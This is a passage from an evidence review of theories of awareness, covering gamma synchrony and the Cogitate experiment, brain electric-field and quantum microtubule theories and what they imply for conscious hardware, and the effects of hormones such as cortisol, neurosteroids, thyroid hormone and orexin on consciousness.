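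*The Easy Part of the Hard Problem* (Hunt and Schooler, 2019) makes a much broader claim, that synchrony combines many tiny experiences into one person's. It starts from panpsychism, the view that all matter has at least a trace of experience. Hunt and Schooler propose that these traces combine through resonance, in which things that vibrate near one another can settle into a shared frequency and so exchange information and energy faster. In mammalian brains, they propose, the resonance that combines experiences is a mix of gamma, beta and theta synchrony. In their theory, the limits of the resulting mind depend on how fast signals travel between its parts and on the frequency they share.

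Resonance theory's examples of synchrony include fireflies flashing together and the Moon, which turns once on its axis for each orbit of the Earth. Synchrony is so common that it cannot by itself show that a single mind is present. Synchrony in the brain also fits the theories of Singer and Fries, which do not require all matter to have experience. Resonance theory's distinctive claim, that synchrony merges experiences, therefore depends almost entirely on accepting panpsychism first.

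### The Cogitate experiment

The largest test of synchrony and awareness was part of Cogitate, a project that set global workspace theory against integrated information theory. In global workspace theory, the prefrontal cortex is especially important. According to integrated information theory, awareness depends on how the parts of a physical system affect one another, and in humans the relevant parts are mainly at the back of the cortex. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on what each theory predicted and what would count as failure. Researchers committed to neither theory then collected and analysed the data, which Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

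The study had 256 participants. Of these, 120 had functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood flow, and 102 had magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic field from outside the head. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside the skull. For the first two methods, the researchers used about a third of the usable data to settle the details of their analysis and tested the predictions on the rest.

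Everyone saw faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, one at a time, for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds each. All were easy to see. Participants watched for two particular targets in each block. When the targets were a face and an object, for example, the letters did not matter to the task, so the researchers could study responses to things that people saw but had no reason to report.

One prediction concerned where the brain holds information about what a person sees. A program could tell from activity at the back of the cortex whether a patient was looking at a face or an object, with over 95% accuracy, for roughly as long as the picture lasted. With prefrontal activity, its accuracy was about 70%, and only for 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. Activity at the back of the cortex also showed which way a face was turned, but the prefrontal cortex gave at most a weak magnetic signal of this, which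 may have come from another part of the brain. This is a problem for workspace theory, since participants saw which way the faces were turned.

The theories also differed on how long the activity should last. Integrated information theorists expected activity at the back of the cortex to continue for as long as the picture did, and it did so at 25 of 657 electrodes. Workspace theorists expected a burst of prefrontal activity when the picture appeared and another when it vanished. Many of the 655 prefrontal electrodes responded when the picture appeared, but none showed both bursts in the main analysis. Integrated information theory also had a problem, because information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second even when the face stayed on the screen.

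Those results mostly concern high-gamma activity, which the researchers used as a sign of how much neurons were firing. The last prediction was about synchrony. Integrated information theory predicted that areas that respond to faces or objects would stay in gamma synchrony with early visual areas throughout the experience. Workspace theory predicted brief synchrony between the face or object areas and the prefrontal cortex, about 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the picture appeared. To test both predictions, the researchers measured how consistent the timing between two waves was across trials. Consistency is high if one wave always peaks 5 milliseconds after the other, and close to zero if the gap varies at random.

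The sustained gamma synchrony did not appear. Areas that respond to faces or objects did synchronise with early visual areas, but for less than 0.75 seconds and at 2 to 25 Hz, which is below the gamma range. Both areas react at a fixed time after a picture appears, which explains most of this synchrony, just as two people can jump at the same bang without communicating. The electrodes also showed none of the synchrony with the prefrontal cortex that workspace theory had predicted. Magnetic recordings showed some for faces, but it too was early, slow and mostly a reaction to the picture.

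The failure to find gamma synchrony is only weak to moderate evidence that it was absent. Ferrante and colleagues calculated how much better the electrode data fitted the absence of the predicted synchrony than its presence. The ratios ranged from 1.15, which is almost no evidence, to 4.9, which is moderate. Only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The magnetic recordings, which covered every participant's visual cortex, also favoured the absence of gamma synchrony, by more than 3 to 1, but they are less precise about location.

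The researchers then explored a different measure, which tracks whether two signals grow stronger and weaker together, regardless of the timing of their waves. On this measure, the prefrontal cortex was linked in the gamma range with the areas that respond to faces and objects, at about the time workspace theory predicted. Its links with early visual areas were brief, and there were few for faces. This supports workspace theory, but less strongly than a positive result on the agreed measure would have. It is also weak support for the 40 Hz hypothesis, because two areas can become active together without oscillating in step.

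### How the theorists replied

Supporters of integrated information theory point to the 12 electrodes, and complain that the analysis included electrodes that were active for only part of the time a picture was visible, although the plan had been to use those active throughout. These are reasonable grounds for repeating the test. The supporters also suggest that the important synchrony may occur at lower frequencies. They may be right, but the synchrony found at those frequencies was brief too, so a lower frequency alone would not make the prediction correct.

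The workspace side's reply, *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, counts several results as successes, including the prefrontal response to pictures that were irrelevant to the task. It adds that the experiment had no unseen pictures for comparison, so it could not test the theory's central claim about how conscious and unconscious processing differ. For the same reason, Cogitate cannot show whether a short burst of gamma separates seen pictures from missed ones, though it can show that seeing does not require sustained synchrony if the measurements are good enough.

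Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige think researchers learned more from the experiment about the measurements than about the theories. For example, timing between areas is hard to measure because a large electrode mixes signals from many neurons, and a little noise can hide the relation between two fast waves. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up in macaques and mice that should give better measurements. Fine probes will record individual neurons, and the researchers will compare the timing of their spikes with the rhythms around them. They will also disturb the prefrontal cortex to see whether other areas still carry information about what the animal sees or hears.

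### Rhythms in sleep and under anaesthesia

The evidence so far has mostly been about the contents of awareness. Gamma activity at first looks like a good marker of its level. Ping and colleagues report that gamma generally weakens in dreamless sleep and under propofol. It persists or increases in rapid-eye-movement sleep and under ketamine, when people often have experiences despite being unresponsive.

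Some other studies, however, found that activity at 25 to 40 Hz increased under propofol, especially towards the front of the brain. Gamma synchrony within one side of the brain may even be higher in dreamless sleep than in wakefulness. Ping and colleagues mention several possible reasons for the conflicting results, including differences in the depth of anaesthesia and the definition of gamma. Propofol may also affect slow and fast gamma differently. Even so, a brain can evidently produce plenty of gamma activity without much awareness.

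Muscles make scalp recordings still harder to interpret. In 2007 researchers in Australia temporarily paralysed volunteers who remained awake, and most of the fast activity in their EEG disappeared because it had come from muscles in the head and neck. Anaesthesia relaxes those muscles too, so a fall in scalp gamma might partly reflect muscle relaxation. Tiny jerks of the eyes, which people make even while staring at a fixed point, also produce a brief electrical pulse that looks like gamma activity. Electrodes inside the brain reduce these problems but don't remove them.

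Slow waves are more closely linked to the loss of awareness. Large delta waves appear in deep sleep and under propofol, and more delta activity at the back of the cortex predicts that a sleeper is not dreaming. A plausible reason is that during a slow wave, many neurons in an area fall silent together for a fraction of a second, which interrupts their communication with other areas. This could explain why a magnetic pulse produces only a simple response in a sleeping brain. But delta waves also occur in some forms of dreaming sleep and in some awake people with cognitive disorders, so their location and exact frequency must matter.

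Changes in alpha waves can be a reliable sign of lost awareness without causing it. Under propofol, alpha waves weaken at the back of the head and strengthen at the front. But in the experiments that Ping and colleagues review, suppressing alpha waves did not change whether subjects were unresponsive, and neither did strengthening sleep spindles, the short bursts of 9 to 14 Hz waves typical of light sleep. The methods varied too much to settle whether these rhythms have a causal role, but the frontal alpha waves may just be a side effect of changes in the thalamus and cortex.

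Slow waves probably help to take awareness away, but nobody has shown that a gamma rhythm sustains it.

### Changing a rhythm

Attention is a serious confound in studies of the contents of awareness. Someone who is paying attention is more likely to notice a faint picture and also tends to have stronger gamma in the neurons that respond to it. Gamma will therefore differ between seen and missed pictures even if it contributes nothing to the experience. Ping and colleagues cite experiments in which participants didn't report what they saw, and gamma in the sensory cortex mainly reflected processing that made seeing more likely, which would make it a prerequisite of the experience.

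A better test is to change the rhythm and observe the effect. The simplest method is to show people a light that flickers 40 times a second, which produces a 40 Hz signal in the visual cortex. But the neurons may just be responding to each flash, so this reveals little about rhythms that the brain generates itself. Other researchers pass a weak alternating current through the scalp. Ichim and colleagues describe a study in which a 40 Hz current over the prefrontal cortex helped healthy people solve difficult logic problems faster. People have also done better on memory tasks when a current brought a slow rhythm into closer synchrony. These results suggest that rhythms affect thinking and memory, though a person can remember more words without experiencing anything differently at the time.

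In 2014 Joshua Siegle and his colleagues tested perception more directly, in mice. They used light to make fast inhibitory cells fire at a gamma frequency in the part of the cortex that receives signals from the whiskers. The mice became better at detecting faint touches but worse at detecting strong ones. Detection of faint touches improved only when signals from the whiskers reached the cortex 20 to 25 milliseconds after the inhibitory cells fired, when the inhibition should have faded. At other times the artificial rhythm made no difference or made detection worse.

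This is good evidence for Fries's idea that signals get through better at certain points in a cycle. It is weaker evidence about awareness, because a mouse that responds to a touch has shown only that it detected the touch. The rhythm may have helped a faint signal reach the circuits that produce the experience without itself being part of the experience.

### Flies, octopuses and the by-product view

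Many neuroscientists think brain rhythms are by-products. In *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness* (Godfrey-Smith, 2026), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith says that rhythms, on this view, are like the hum of an old computer, which changes with what the machine is doing but plays no part in its computations. Synchrony can also arise without serving a purpose. Two pendulum clocks on the same wall, for example, may fall into step because each slightly shakes the other.

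Other animals provide evidence for both sides. Bees, flies and octopuses have brain rhythms similar to human ones, and jellyfish-like animals, which have neurons but no brain, have simpler rhythms. Perhaps oscillating is just something nervous systems do. If these jellyfish-like animals are not aware, having a rhythm is not enough for awareness. However, Godfrey-Smith points out that the rhythms of bees, flies and octopuses also change with sleep, anaesthesia and attention, much as they do in people.

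His most detailed example is a 2020 experiment on flies by Martyna Grabowska and her colleagues. They could tell from beta rhythms in a fly's brain which of several objects it was attending to. When they activated a reward circuit, the fly switched its attention to an object it would normally find less interesting, and the beta rhythms changed accordingly. Insects have no cortex, so the link between attention and rhythms does not depend on the details of mammalian wiring.

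That makes a coincidence unlikely, but the rhythm could still be a by-product. If attention always makes groups of neurons excite one another more strongly, those groups may oscillate in every species without the oscillation having any effect. Grabowska's team changed the fly's attention and found that the rhythm changed in response. Godfrey-Smith acknowledges that it would be more convincing to change the rhythm and see whether attention changed as a result. The mouse experiment did roughly that for touch, and its result counts against the view that gamma never has any effect.

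Godfrey-Smith also has a more speculative reason for taking rhythms seriously. Along with whatever a person is attending to, their experience includes background sounds, mood, energy and the feel of their body. He thinks large-scale rhythms are well suited to explaining this because many influences can alter them at once. The resemblance is suggestive, but many other large-scale brain processes also respond to several influences at once.

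The best-supported role of gamma in shaping the contents of awareness is to help some signals get through at the expense of others. That could affect what a person sees or feels without the rhythm being part of the experience. It also fits the brief synchrony in the Cogitate experiment better than the idea that an object stays in view because its neurons keep oscillating together. A silicon system that timed its signals with a clock would need brain-like oscillations only if the rhythm were itself part of the experience. Godfrey-Smith suspects that it is, but none of these experiments has shown this.

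## Could awareness lie in the brain's electric field or in quantum events?

Neurons that oscillate together produce an electric field that extends through the tissue around them. Most neuroscientists regard the field as a by-product, useful because EEG can detect it. A few theorists think awareness occurs in the field itself. Others attribute it to quantum events in microtubules, which are protein tubes inside neurons. If either group is right, a chip could copy every connection and every spike in a brain and still not be aware.

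### How neurons make a field

When a synapse lets positive ions into the top of a long pyramidal neuron, current flows down inside the cell, out through the membrane lower down, and back up through the surrounding fluid. This briefly makes the fluid near the synapse slightly more negative than the fluid near the cell body. The electric fields of many neurons add up, as they do in the EEG, because the cells are parallel. If they pointed in random directions, their fields would mostly cancel.

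Researchers measure the strength of the brain's electric field as the change in voltage over a distance. *Weak Sinusoidal Electric Fields Entrain Spontaneous Ca Transients in the Dendritic Tufts* reports that typical strengths in the hippocampus of active animals are 2 to 4 millivolts per millimetre (mV/mm) during theta rhythms and 0.5 mV/mm during gamma rhythms. Brief events called sharp waves can reach 8 to 14 mV/mm.

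The field also acts on the neurons within it, an effect called ephaptic coupling. Because the voltage outside a cell differs between its top and bottom, the membrane voltage shifts slightly up at one end and down at the other. *Ephaptic coupling of cortical neurons* (Anastassiou, Perin and colleagues, 2011) measured shifts of less than 0.5 millivolts at the cell body in slices of rat cortex. A resting neuron typically needs a shift of 10 to 20 millivolts to reach its threshold, so the field can hardly make a quiet neuron fire, but it can change when a neuron close to threshold fires. In the slices, spikes synchronized with the field, especially when it varied fewer than eight times a second.

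Connected neurons can amplify the effect. *Effects of weak transcranial alternating current stimulation on brain activity* describes slices of ferret cortex in which fields of 0.5 to 4 mV/mm altered slow waves by slightly affecting many linked cells at once. *A historical review of ephaptic field research* describes another experiment, in which slow waves crossed a cut in the tissue up to 0.4 millimetres wide, where no synapse could have carried them.

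The evidence from living brains is mixed. *Transcranial alternating current stimulation entrains alpha oscillations by preferential phase synchronization* reports that fields below 0.5 mV/mm influenced the timing of spikes in ferrets. In people, *Low frequency transcranial electrical stimulation does not entrain sleep rhythms* found no effect on sleep rhythms, but the applied field was about a tenth as strong as the brain's own. So ephaptic coupling is real, but synapses have much larger effects. Shifman and Lewis (2017), in *Neural Synchronization Through Electric Field Effects*, describe the usual assumption that the coupling is too diffuse to matter much, except in a few special circuits.

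### McFadden's and Pockett's theories

Johnjoe McFadden proposes that awareness is information that the brain's electromagnetic field brings together. Suppose someone sees a friend's face and hears the friend's voice. Different neurons respond to each, but if they fire in synchrony, their fields combine into a larger pattern that reflects both. That pattern nudges neurons that are close to firing, which affects what the person says or does. The field acts like a global workspace, except that it broadcasts through space instead of along nerve fibres.

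Susan Pockett identifies experiences with particular spatial patterns in the brain's electric field. Percy, Parra-Hinojosa and colleagues report in *The "Actor Framework" for artificial consciousness* that her theory specifies a sequence of negative, positive, neutral and positive charge in the cortex. The first pass of a visual signal through the middle layer of the cortex does not produce this pattern, but feedback to the top layer does. Pockett therefore agrees with Lamme that feedback matters, but she thinks it matters only because of the field it creates. She has also considered that experiences may have no effect on behaviour, in which case her theory, unlike McFadden's, would not need ephaptic coupling.

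Poom (2026), in *Electromagnetic field theories of conscious experience*, suggests that slow, widespread waves give people the sense of a space around them, while fast local waves supply the objects in it. This is hard to reconcile with a theory in which the field influences behaviour, because the fields of fast gamma waves are weak and Anastassiou's team found the strongest effects on spikes at much lower frequencies. It is therefore unclear how the fast waves could have much influence on what people say about the objects they see.

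### Does one field make one experience?

The main argument for field theories is that experience is unified. A person at a concert sees the stage, hears the music and feels the seat at once. Spikes are separate events in separate cells, and no neuron receives them all, but the electric field extends continuously through the whole brain.

Poom imagines spreading a brain's neurons through a volume as large as the Earth, with roughly ten cubic kilometres for each, and linking them with optical fibres. Each neuron would still receive the same signals, so a functionalist should say that the network is aware. Poom finds it hard to believe that such scattered units could share one experience. But this is an intuition, and a functionalist can reply that distance does not matter if the signals are the same.

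It is also unclear whether a field has the right kind of unity. The voltages at the back and front of the brain are different quantities, and a continuous field between them doesn't mean that either contains information about the other. Information is also lost when the contributions of different neurons add together, since many different patterns of neural activity can produce the same voltage at a given point.

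The field may even be too unified, because it weakens outside the skull but has no edge. Two people on a sofa are in one continuous electromagnetic field, yet they have two minds. The heart also makes a large, coordinated field, but few people think that field is aware. Poom suggests that an experience might end where coherent oscillation or integration falls below some threshold. That could work, but then the field's organisation would unify the experience, and organisation could do the same in a theory based on neurons.

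Some patients have had surgery to cut the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. Poom cites evidence that they still act as one person, although they cannot combine what they see on the left with what they see on the right. He proposes that this is because slow fields bridge the cut and gamma fields do not. However, the two halves remain connected through deeper structures and share a body, which might also explain the behaviour.

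### Separating the field from the neurons

Poom regards the many correlations between EEG and awareness as evidence for field theories. But the currents through active neurons create the field, so the two change together, and researchers cannot tell from an EEG which one matters for awareness. Poom acknowledges that their causal roles are hard to separate.

Early experimenters tried to disrupt the field by placing insulating mica plates on the cortex of animals, and saw little change in behaviour. Poom replies that the plates affected only waves near the surface, and that an animal can behave normally without being aware of what it is doing. The second reply fits Pockett's view better than McFadden's, because McFadden thinks the field helps guide deliberate action.

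Pockett has proposed using electrodes to cancel the field outside neurons without disrupting their firing. This would be a much better test, but the results would be difficult to interpret. People use neurons and muscles to report their experiences, so if every neuron fired as before, they would give the same report even if their experience had vanished. If the report changed, the field must have influenced some neurons, and researchers would still have to work out whether they had removed the experience itself or just a signal that helps to produce it. In 2025, Percy and colleagues searched for field theories and found 21, but they found no direct experimental confirmation of any of the proposed mechanisms.

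### Quantum collapse in microtubules

In quantum physics, a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of states such as being here and being there. Anyone who measures its position finds it in only one place. Physicists disagree about whether the superposition really "collapses" into one state. Roger Penrose thinks it does, and that gravity is responsible even when nobody is measuring. Each possible arrangement of mass would curve space and time differently, which makes the combination unstable. Its expected lifetime is

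τ = ħ / E

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and E is a gravitational energy that depends on how much the two arrangements of mass differ. The more mass is involved, the sooner the collapse.

Penrose connects this with the mind through a theorem by Kurt Gödel. He argues that mathematicians can recognise truths that no computer following a fixed set of rules could prove, so understanding must involve something that no computer can calculate. He suggests that collapse supplies it. Critics object that the argument assumes mathematicians' reasoning is free of contradictions and that they can know it is.

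The anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested microtubules as the location. These hollow tubes, made of a protein called tubulin and about 25 millionths of a millimetre wide, help cells keep their shape and transport materials. In Penrose and Hameroff's theory, orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), many tubulin molecules enter a superposition of two shapes, and each collapse is a moment of experience. According to *Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026), the original version had 40 collapses per second, to match the gamma rhythm, and each would involve about 20 billion tubulins, as many as a few thousand neurons contain.

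### How long could a superposition last?

Those tubulins would have to stay in superposition for 25 milliseconds. If a nearby particle responds differently to the two states, it carries away information about them, and the superposition is lost for practical purposes. This process, called decoherence, happens very easily in warm, wet cells.

Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, estimated how fast. If a neuron were both firing and not firing, about a million sodium ions would be both inside and outside the cell, and collisions would end the superposition within about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. For microtubules, he considered an electrical disturbance in two places along the tube at once, and calculated its lifetime as roughly

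τ ≈ a³√(mkT) / (Ngq²s)

Here a is the distance to the nearest ion in the surrounding fluid, m is that ion's mass and q its charge, T is the temperature, N is the number of charges in the disturbance, and s is the distance between its two positions. Both k and g are physical constants. With about 1,000 charges and positions at least a tube's width apart, the answer was 10⁻¹³ seconds, about 250 billion times too short.

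Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, replied that Tegmark had tested the wrong model. They said the two states in Orch OR are separated by only about the width of an atomic nucleus, or 10⁻¹⁵ metres, which makes s tens of millions of times smaller than in Tegmark's calculation. They also replaced the net charge with tubulin's uneven distribution of charge and accounted for how the surroundings weaken electrical forces. With these changes, they calculated that the superposition would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They proposed that ordered water and a protein gel shield the microtubules, extending this to 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds.

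They also pointed out that Tegmark's formula gives shorter lifetimes at lower temperatures, the opposite of what physicists observe. This is a good reason to distrust the formula near absolute zero, but it is not evidence that superpositions last long at body temperature.

Much of the disagreement comes from the separation, s. *Quantum Models of Mind* used Hagan and colleagues' figure for tubulin's charge distribution but a separation like Tegmark's, and got about 10⁻¹⁰ seconds. The much smaller separation that Hagan and colleagues assume is hard to reconcile with two different protein shapes. According to *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026), the position of a nucleus even in a cold germanium crystal is spread over about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres, which is thousands of times that separation.

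Later versions of Orch OR require shorter-lived superpositions. At ten million collapses a second, each one has to last only 10⁻⁷ seconds. But faster collapse requires more mass, so Ma and Wang estimate that each one would need about 10¹⁵ tubulins. Nobody has observed a superposition remotely like this in a brain.

There is no direct evidence for gravitational collapse either. Searches with underground detectors have not found the faint radiation that a related theory by Lajos Diósi predicts. Curceanu and colleagues explain that this rules out one simple version of Diósi's theory. Penrose's proposal does not predict the radiation, so it remains untested.

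### Microtubules and anaesthetics

Supporters of Orch OR point to experiments in which anaesthetics affect microtubules. When light excites tryptophan, a building block of tubulin, the energy can travel along the microtubule. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* reports that the energy travelled 6.6 nanometres on average, and 12 to 15% less when researchers added an anaesthetic. Even without the anaesthetic, that average is less than the length of one pair of tubulins, and the microtubules were in a solution, not in a living brain.

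Gassab, Pusuluk and Craddock (2026), in *Quantum Information Flow in Microtubule Tryptophan Networks*, simulated how this energy spread among eight tryptophans. Quantum coherence mostly disappeared within about a billionth of a second in states that emit light quickly, but lasted tens of billionths of a second in states that barely emit any. The main equations include energy lost as light but not collisions with surrounding molecules. The simulated states involve electrons excited by ultraviolet light, whereas Orch OR requires a superposition of protein shapes. Gassab and colleagues do not assume that neurons use these states to compute.

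Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, gave eight rats a drug that stabilises microtubules. Under the anaesthetic isoflurane, the rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose the reflex that turns them over when placed on their backs. But the sessions with the drug always came after the sessions without it, and repeated anaesthesia can cause tolerance. In four rats that never received the drug, the time also rose by 69 seconds over a longer series of sessions. Khan and colleagues estimate that tolerance accounts for no more than about 40 seconds of the delay in the main experiment.

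Ma and Wang report that a later study in mice, using other drugs, had broadly similar results. Microtubules may therefore play some part in anaesthesia. But they also help transport materials within neurons and can influence firing, so a drug that stabilises them could alter the response to an anaesthetic without any quantum effect. The evidence for Orch OR would be stronger if researchers found a quantum state in living neurons that anaesthetics disrupt at the doses that remove awareness.

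### What the theories imply for hardware

Chandaria and colleagues point out that engineers design digital chips to suppress stray interactions between circuits. The chips still contain fields, and a typical transistor uses one to control its current. But designers keep each field's influence local so one bit does not disturb another. On McFadden's theory, such a chip would probably not be aware no matter what program it ran, even a perfect simulation of the brain's field.

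An engineer could also build a device that uses stray fields. Poom describes experiments in which a computer repeatedly varied and selected designs for a reconfigurable chip until the chip could distinguish signals by their timing. Some of the cells the chip needed had no wired connection to the rest and apparently influenced them through electromagnetic fields. A device that met McFadden's requirements might contain many oscillating circuits whose combined field affected when each one fired. On Pockett's theory, the right pattern of charge should be enough for awareness, even if the device made no use of it.

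Ordinary chips depend on quantum physics too, because it governs how their materials conduct electricity. But they compute with bits that are either 0 or 1, never a superposition of both. Quantum computers do use superpositions, but under Orch OR they could be aware only if those superpositions involved enough mass, and lasted long enough, for gravity to collapse them before a measurement or an outside disturbance did.

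Hartmut Neven, who works on quantum computing at Google, and his colleagues have proposed instead that experience arises when a superposition forms. On that view, even existing quantum computers would have some kind of experience. But superpositions form all the time in ordinary matter, so the theory has to explain why a brain has one rich experience and a stone presumably does not.

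## What do hormones and other body signals do to awareness?

A machine that copied every neuron, spike and electric field in a brain would still have no blood, and so no hormones. That would be a serious omission if hormones are part of awareness itself. If they only keep the brain working, a machine might do without them, just as a titanium heart can pump blood without the oxygen that heart muscle needs.

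### The cortisol loop

Suppose a driver has to swerve to avoid a lorry. Nerves speed up her heart within a second or two. Meanwhile, neurons in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, release corticotropin-releasing hormone (CRH) into tiny blood vessels that lead to the pituitary gland just below. The pituitary responds by releasing adrenocorticotropic hormone (ACTH) into the bloodstream. ACTH prompts the adrenal glands, above the kidneys, to make the stress hormone cortisol, which raises blood sugar and reduces inflammation, among other effects.

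Cortisol also travels back to the brain. According to *I "Gut" Rhythm*, it can enter almost any cell, where it binds to receptor proteins that move into the nucleus and attach to DNA near particular genes. In the hypothalamus and pituitary, this reduces CRH and ACTH, and therefore cortisol. This is negative feedback, in which a product reduces its own production. *Glucocorticoid action in the anterior pituitary gland* (Shipston, 2022) also describes a faster kind, which affects pituitary cells without first changing gene activity.

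*Regulation of ultradian pulsatility and stress responses in the human hypothalamic–pituitary–adrenal axis* (Lombard, Upton and colleagues, 2026) analysed blood samples taken from ten healthy people over 24 hours. Cortisol rose for about eight hours overnight, peaked in the morning and fell for the rest of the day. Within this daily cycle, it also pulsed every 100 to 250 minutes. Changes in cortisol followed changes in ACTH by about 14 minutes on average, but this figure is rough because seven of the ten people gave blood only every 20 minutes.

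The delay may explain the pulses. By the time cortisol is high enough to suppress ACTH, more cortisol is already on its way, so the level overshoots, much as someone adjusting a slow shower tends to turn the tap too far one way and then too far the other. Lombard and colleagues built a mathematical model of the pituitary and adrenal glands that pulses for this reason, even when CRH stays constant. They assumed that these glands generate the pulses, so a good fit does not prove that they do. But they also cite an experiment on sheep in which the pulses continued after surgeons had disconnected the hypothalamus from the pituitary.

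### How hormones reach neurons

Many molecules in the blood cannot easily enter the brain, because the cells lining its blood vessels form a tight barrier. Steroids, such as cortisol and progesterone, can pass through because they dissolve in fat. The stomach releases the hormone ghrelin before meals, and fat tissue releases the hormone leptin. Quigley, Kanoski and colleagues report in *Functions of Interoception* that both hormones appear to act on the brain both directly and through nerves from the body's organs.

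Blood takes about a minute to go round the body of someone at rest. Hormonal effects that depend on genes usually take at least tens of minutes, because the cell has to make new proteins, and they can last for days. Experience can change in a fraction of a second. A person could glance at thousands of different things in the 14 minutes between a rise in ACTH and a rise in cortisol, so the level of cortisol cannot determine which of them the person is seeing. It could still contribute to slowly changing experiences, such as moods, or to being awake at all.

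### Steroids that work as anaesthetics

In 1941 the physiologist Hans Selye injected progesterone and related steroids into the abdomens of rats and found that they acted as anaesthetics. Tateiwa and Evers (2024), in *Neurosteroids and their potential as a safer class of general anesthetics*, note that the effect came on slowly and was stronger in females. This suggests that the rats' bodies converted the steroids into another substance that caused the anaesthesia. For progesterone, that substance is allopregnanolone, and female rats have more of an enzyme needed to make it.

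Allopregnanolone acts on GABA-A receptors, which are channels that open when the neurotransmitter GABA binds to them. In adult neurons, the open channels let in negative chloride ions, which make the cell harder to excite. When allopregnanolone also binds, the same amount of GABA lets in more chloride. Propofol works mainly through the same receptors.

To check this explanation, researchers made a mirror image of the allopregnanolone molecule. It dissolves in fat equally well but fits proteins differently. The original strengthened the receptors' currents and anaesthetised tadpoles and mice, while the mirror image barely affected the currents and did not anaesthetise them. The anaesthesia therefore cannot come from a general effect on fatty membranes. It does not depend on progesterone's own receptors either, since *Comparative electrophysiological study of neuroactive steroid-induced hypnosis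 in mice* cites experiments in which allopregnanolone still worked in animals without them.

Steroids anaesthetise people too. From 1972 to 1984 doctors used Althesin, an anaesthetic whose main ingredient is a close relative of allopregnanolone. It took effect and wore off quickly, but its castor-oil solvent occasionally caused severe allergic-type reactions. More recently, doctors have given allopregnanolone itself, under the name brexanolone, as a 60-hour infusion for depression after childbirth. In trial results listed by the database DrugCentral, 3% of 102 patients on the recommended dose lost consciousness, as did 5% of 38 on a lower dose and none of 107 on placebo. The US drug regulator, the FDA, put a prominent warning about this on the label.

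A substance that the body makes from a hormone can therefore remove awareness. But it does so by strengthening inhibition, as do many drugs unrelated to hormones. These experiments also show only the effects of too much of the steroid, not whether an ordinary amount contributes to awareness.

### Severe thyroid deficiency

Too little of a hormone can also impair awareness. Thyroid hormone makes most cells use energy faster. In a severe deficiency, the body cools, the heart slows and breathing weakens, while the person grows drowsy over weeks or months. Doctors call the resulting emergency myxoedema coma. *Severe Myxedema Coma With Neurological, Cardiac, and Renal Involvement* gives a rate of roughly one case per million people a year at most. Despite the name, most patients are not in a coma, according to Taylor, Gibb and colleagues (2026) in *Management of endocrine emergencies*. Up to half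 of patients may die even with treatment.

*Myxedema Coma* (Acharya, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a 72-year-old woman who arrived at hospital after three days of worsening confusion. Her thyroid hormone level was far below normal. Doctors treated her with intravenous thyroid hormones, and her mental state returned to what it had been before.

Her recovery suggests that the hormone mattered, but she was also malnourished. Taylor and colleagues warn doctors not to assume that the thyroid alone explains a patient's impaired consciousness, since an infection or low sodium may be responsible. These patients can also have low blood sugar, too little oxygen or too much carbon dioxide, any of which can impair consciousness even in someone with a healthy thyroid. Thyroid hormone may therefore support awareness only by keeping neurons warm and supplied with sugar and oxygen.

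### Orexin and staying awake

Orexin, which has a more specific role in wakefulness, is a peptide (a short chain of amino acids) made by a small group of neurons in the hypothalamus. These neurons release it within the brain, including onto the cells that supply histamine, noradrenaline and serotonin. This makes it a neuromodulator rather than a classical hormone, which would reach those cells through the blood.

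People with narcolepsy type 1 have lost most of their orexin neurons. They are very sleepy during the day, and features of rapid-eye-movement sleep intrude on their waking lives. For example, they may hallucinate as they fall asleep, or go limp when they laugh. They usually remain aware during these attacks of limpness, which are called cataplexy.

Alzahrani and Harbi (2026) explain in *Orexin-2 Receptor Agonists in Narcolepsy* that the receptors for orexin still respond after the neurons that make it have gone, so a drug can partly replace the missing signal. Dauvilliers, Plazzi and colleagues (2025) tested one such drug for eight weeks in 112 people in *Oveporexton, an Oral Orexin Receptor 2-Selective Agonist, in Narcolepsy Type 1*. They measured how long participants could stay awake in a quiet, dim room, up to 40 minutes. Twenty minutes or more counts as normal. The average time rose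 by 23.5 minutes among the 21 people who took 2 milligrams twice a day, and fell by 1.2 minutes among those on placebo.

Two larger 12-week trials, with 273 participants in all, tested the same dose. *Oveporexton Improves Wakefulness and Cataplexy in Narcolepsy Type 1* (Grossi, 2026) reports that it increased the time participants stayed awake by 17.6 minutes in one trial and 19.8 in the other, with slight falls on placebo. In the second trial, 69% of those on the drug reached 20 minutes, and nobody on placebo did. The FDA (2026) approved the drug in August 2026 and reported that patients' hallucinations and sleep paralysis had also improved. More than half of those who took it had insomnia, usually for less than a week. Many participants may have guessed they were on the drug, but guessing is unlikely to keep people with narcolepsy awake for an extra 20 minutes.

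These trials are strong evidence that orexin signals help people stay awake, but much weaker evidence that awareness itself depends on orexin, because people with untreated narcolepsy have experiences both while awake and while dreaming.

Alzahrani and Harbi report that half of the drug is still in the blood after about 23 hours, so its level changes far more slowly than the firing of orexin neurons. Staying awake during the day apparently does not require the brain's exact pattern of orexin release, but the insomnia suggests that some of the timing matters.

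### Hunger, stress and mood

Hormones also affect what people feel while they are awake. Quigley and colleagues describe evidence that ghrelin, acting in the hippocampus, can signal hunger even in rats that are full. But the feeling of hunger also depends on how the brain uses these signals. Some people with damage to the hippocampus and nearby areas report being no less hungry after a meal, and will eat several meals in a row. Perhaps their brains can no longer interpret the signals from the gut, or they forget that they have eaten.

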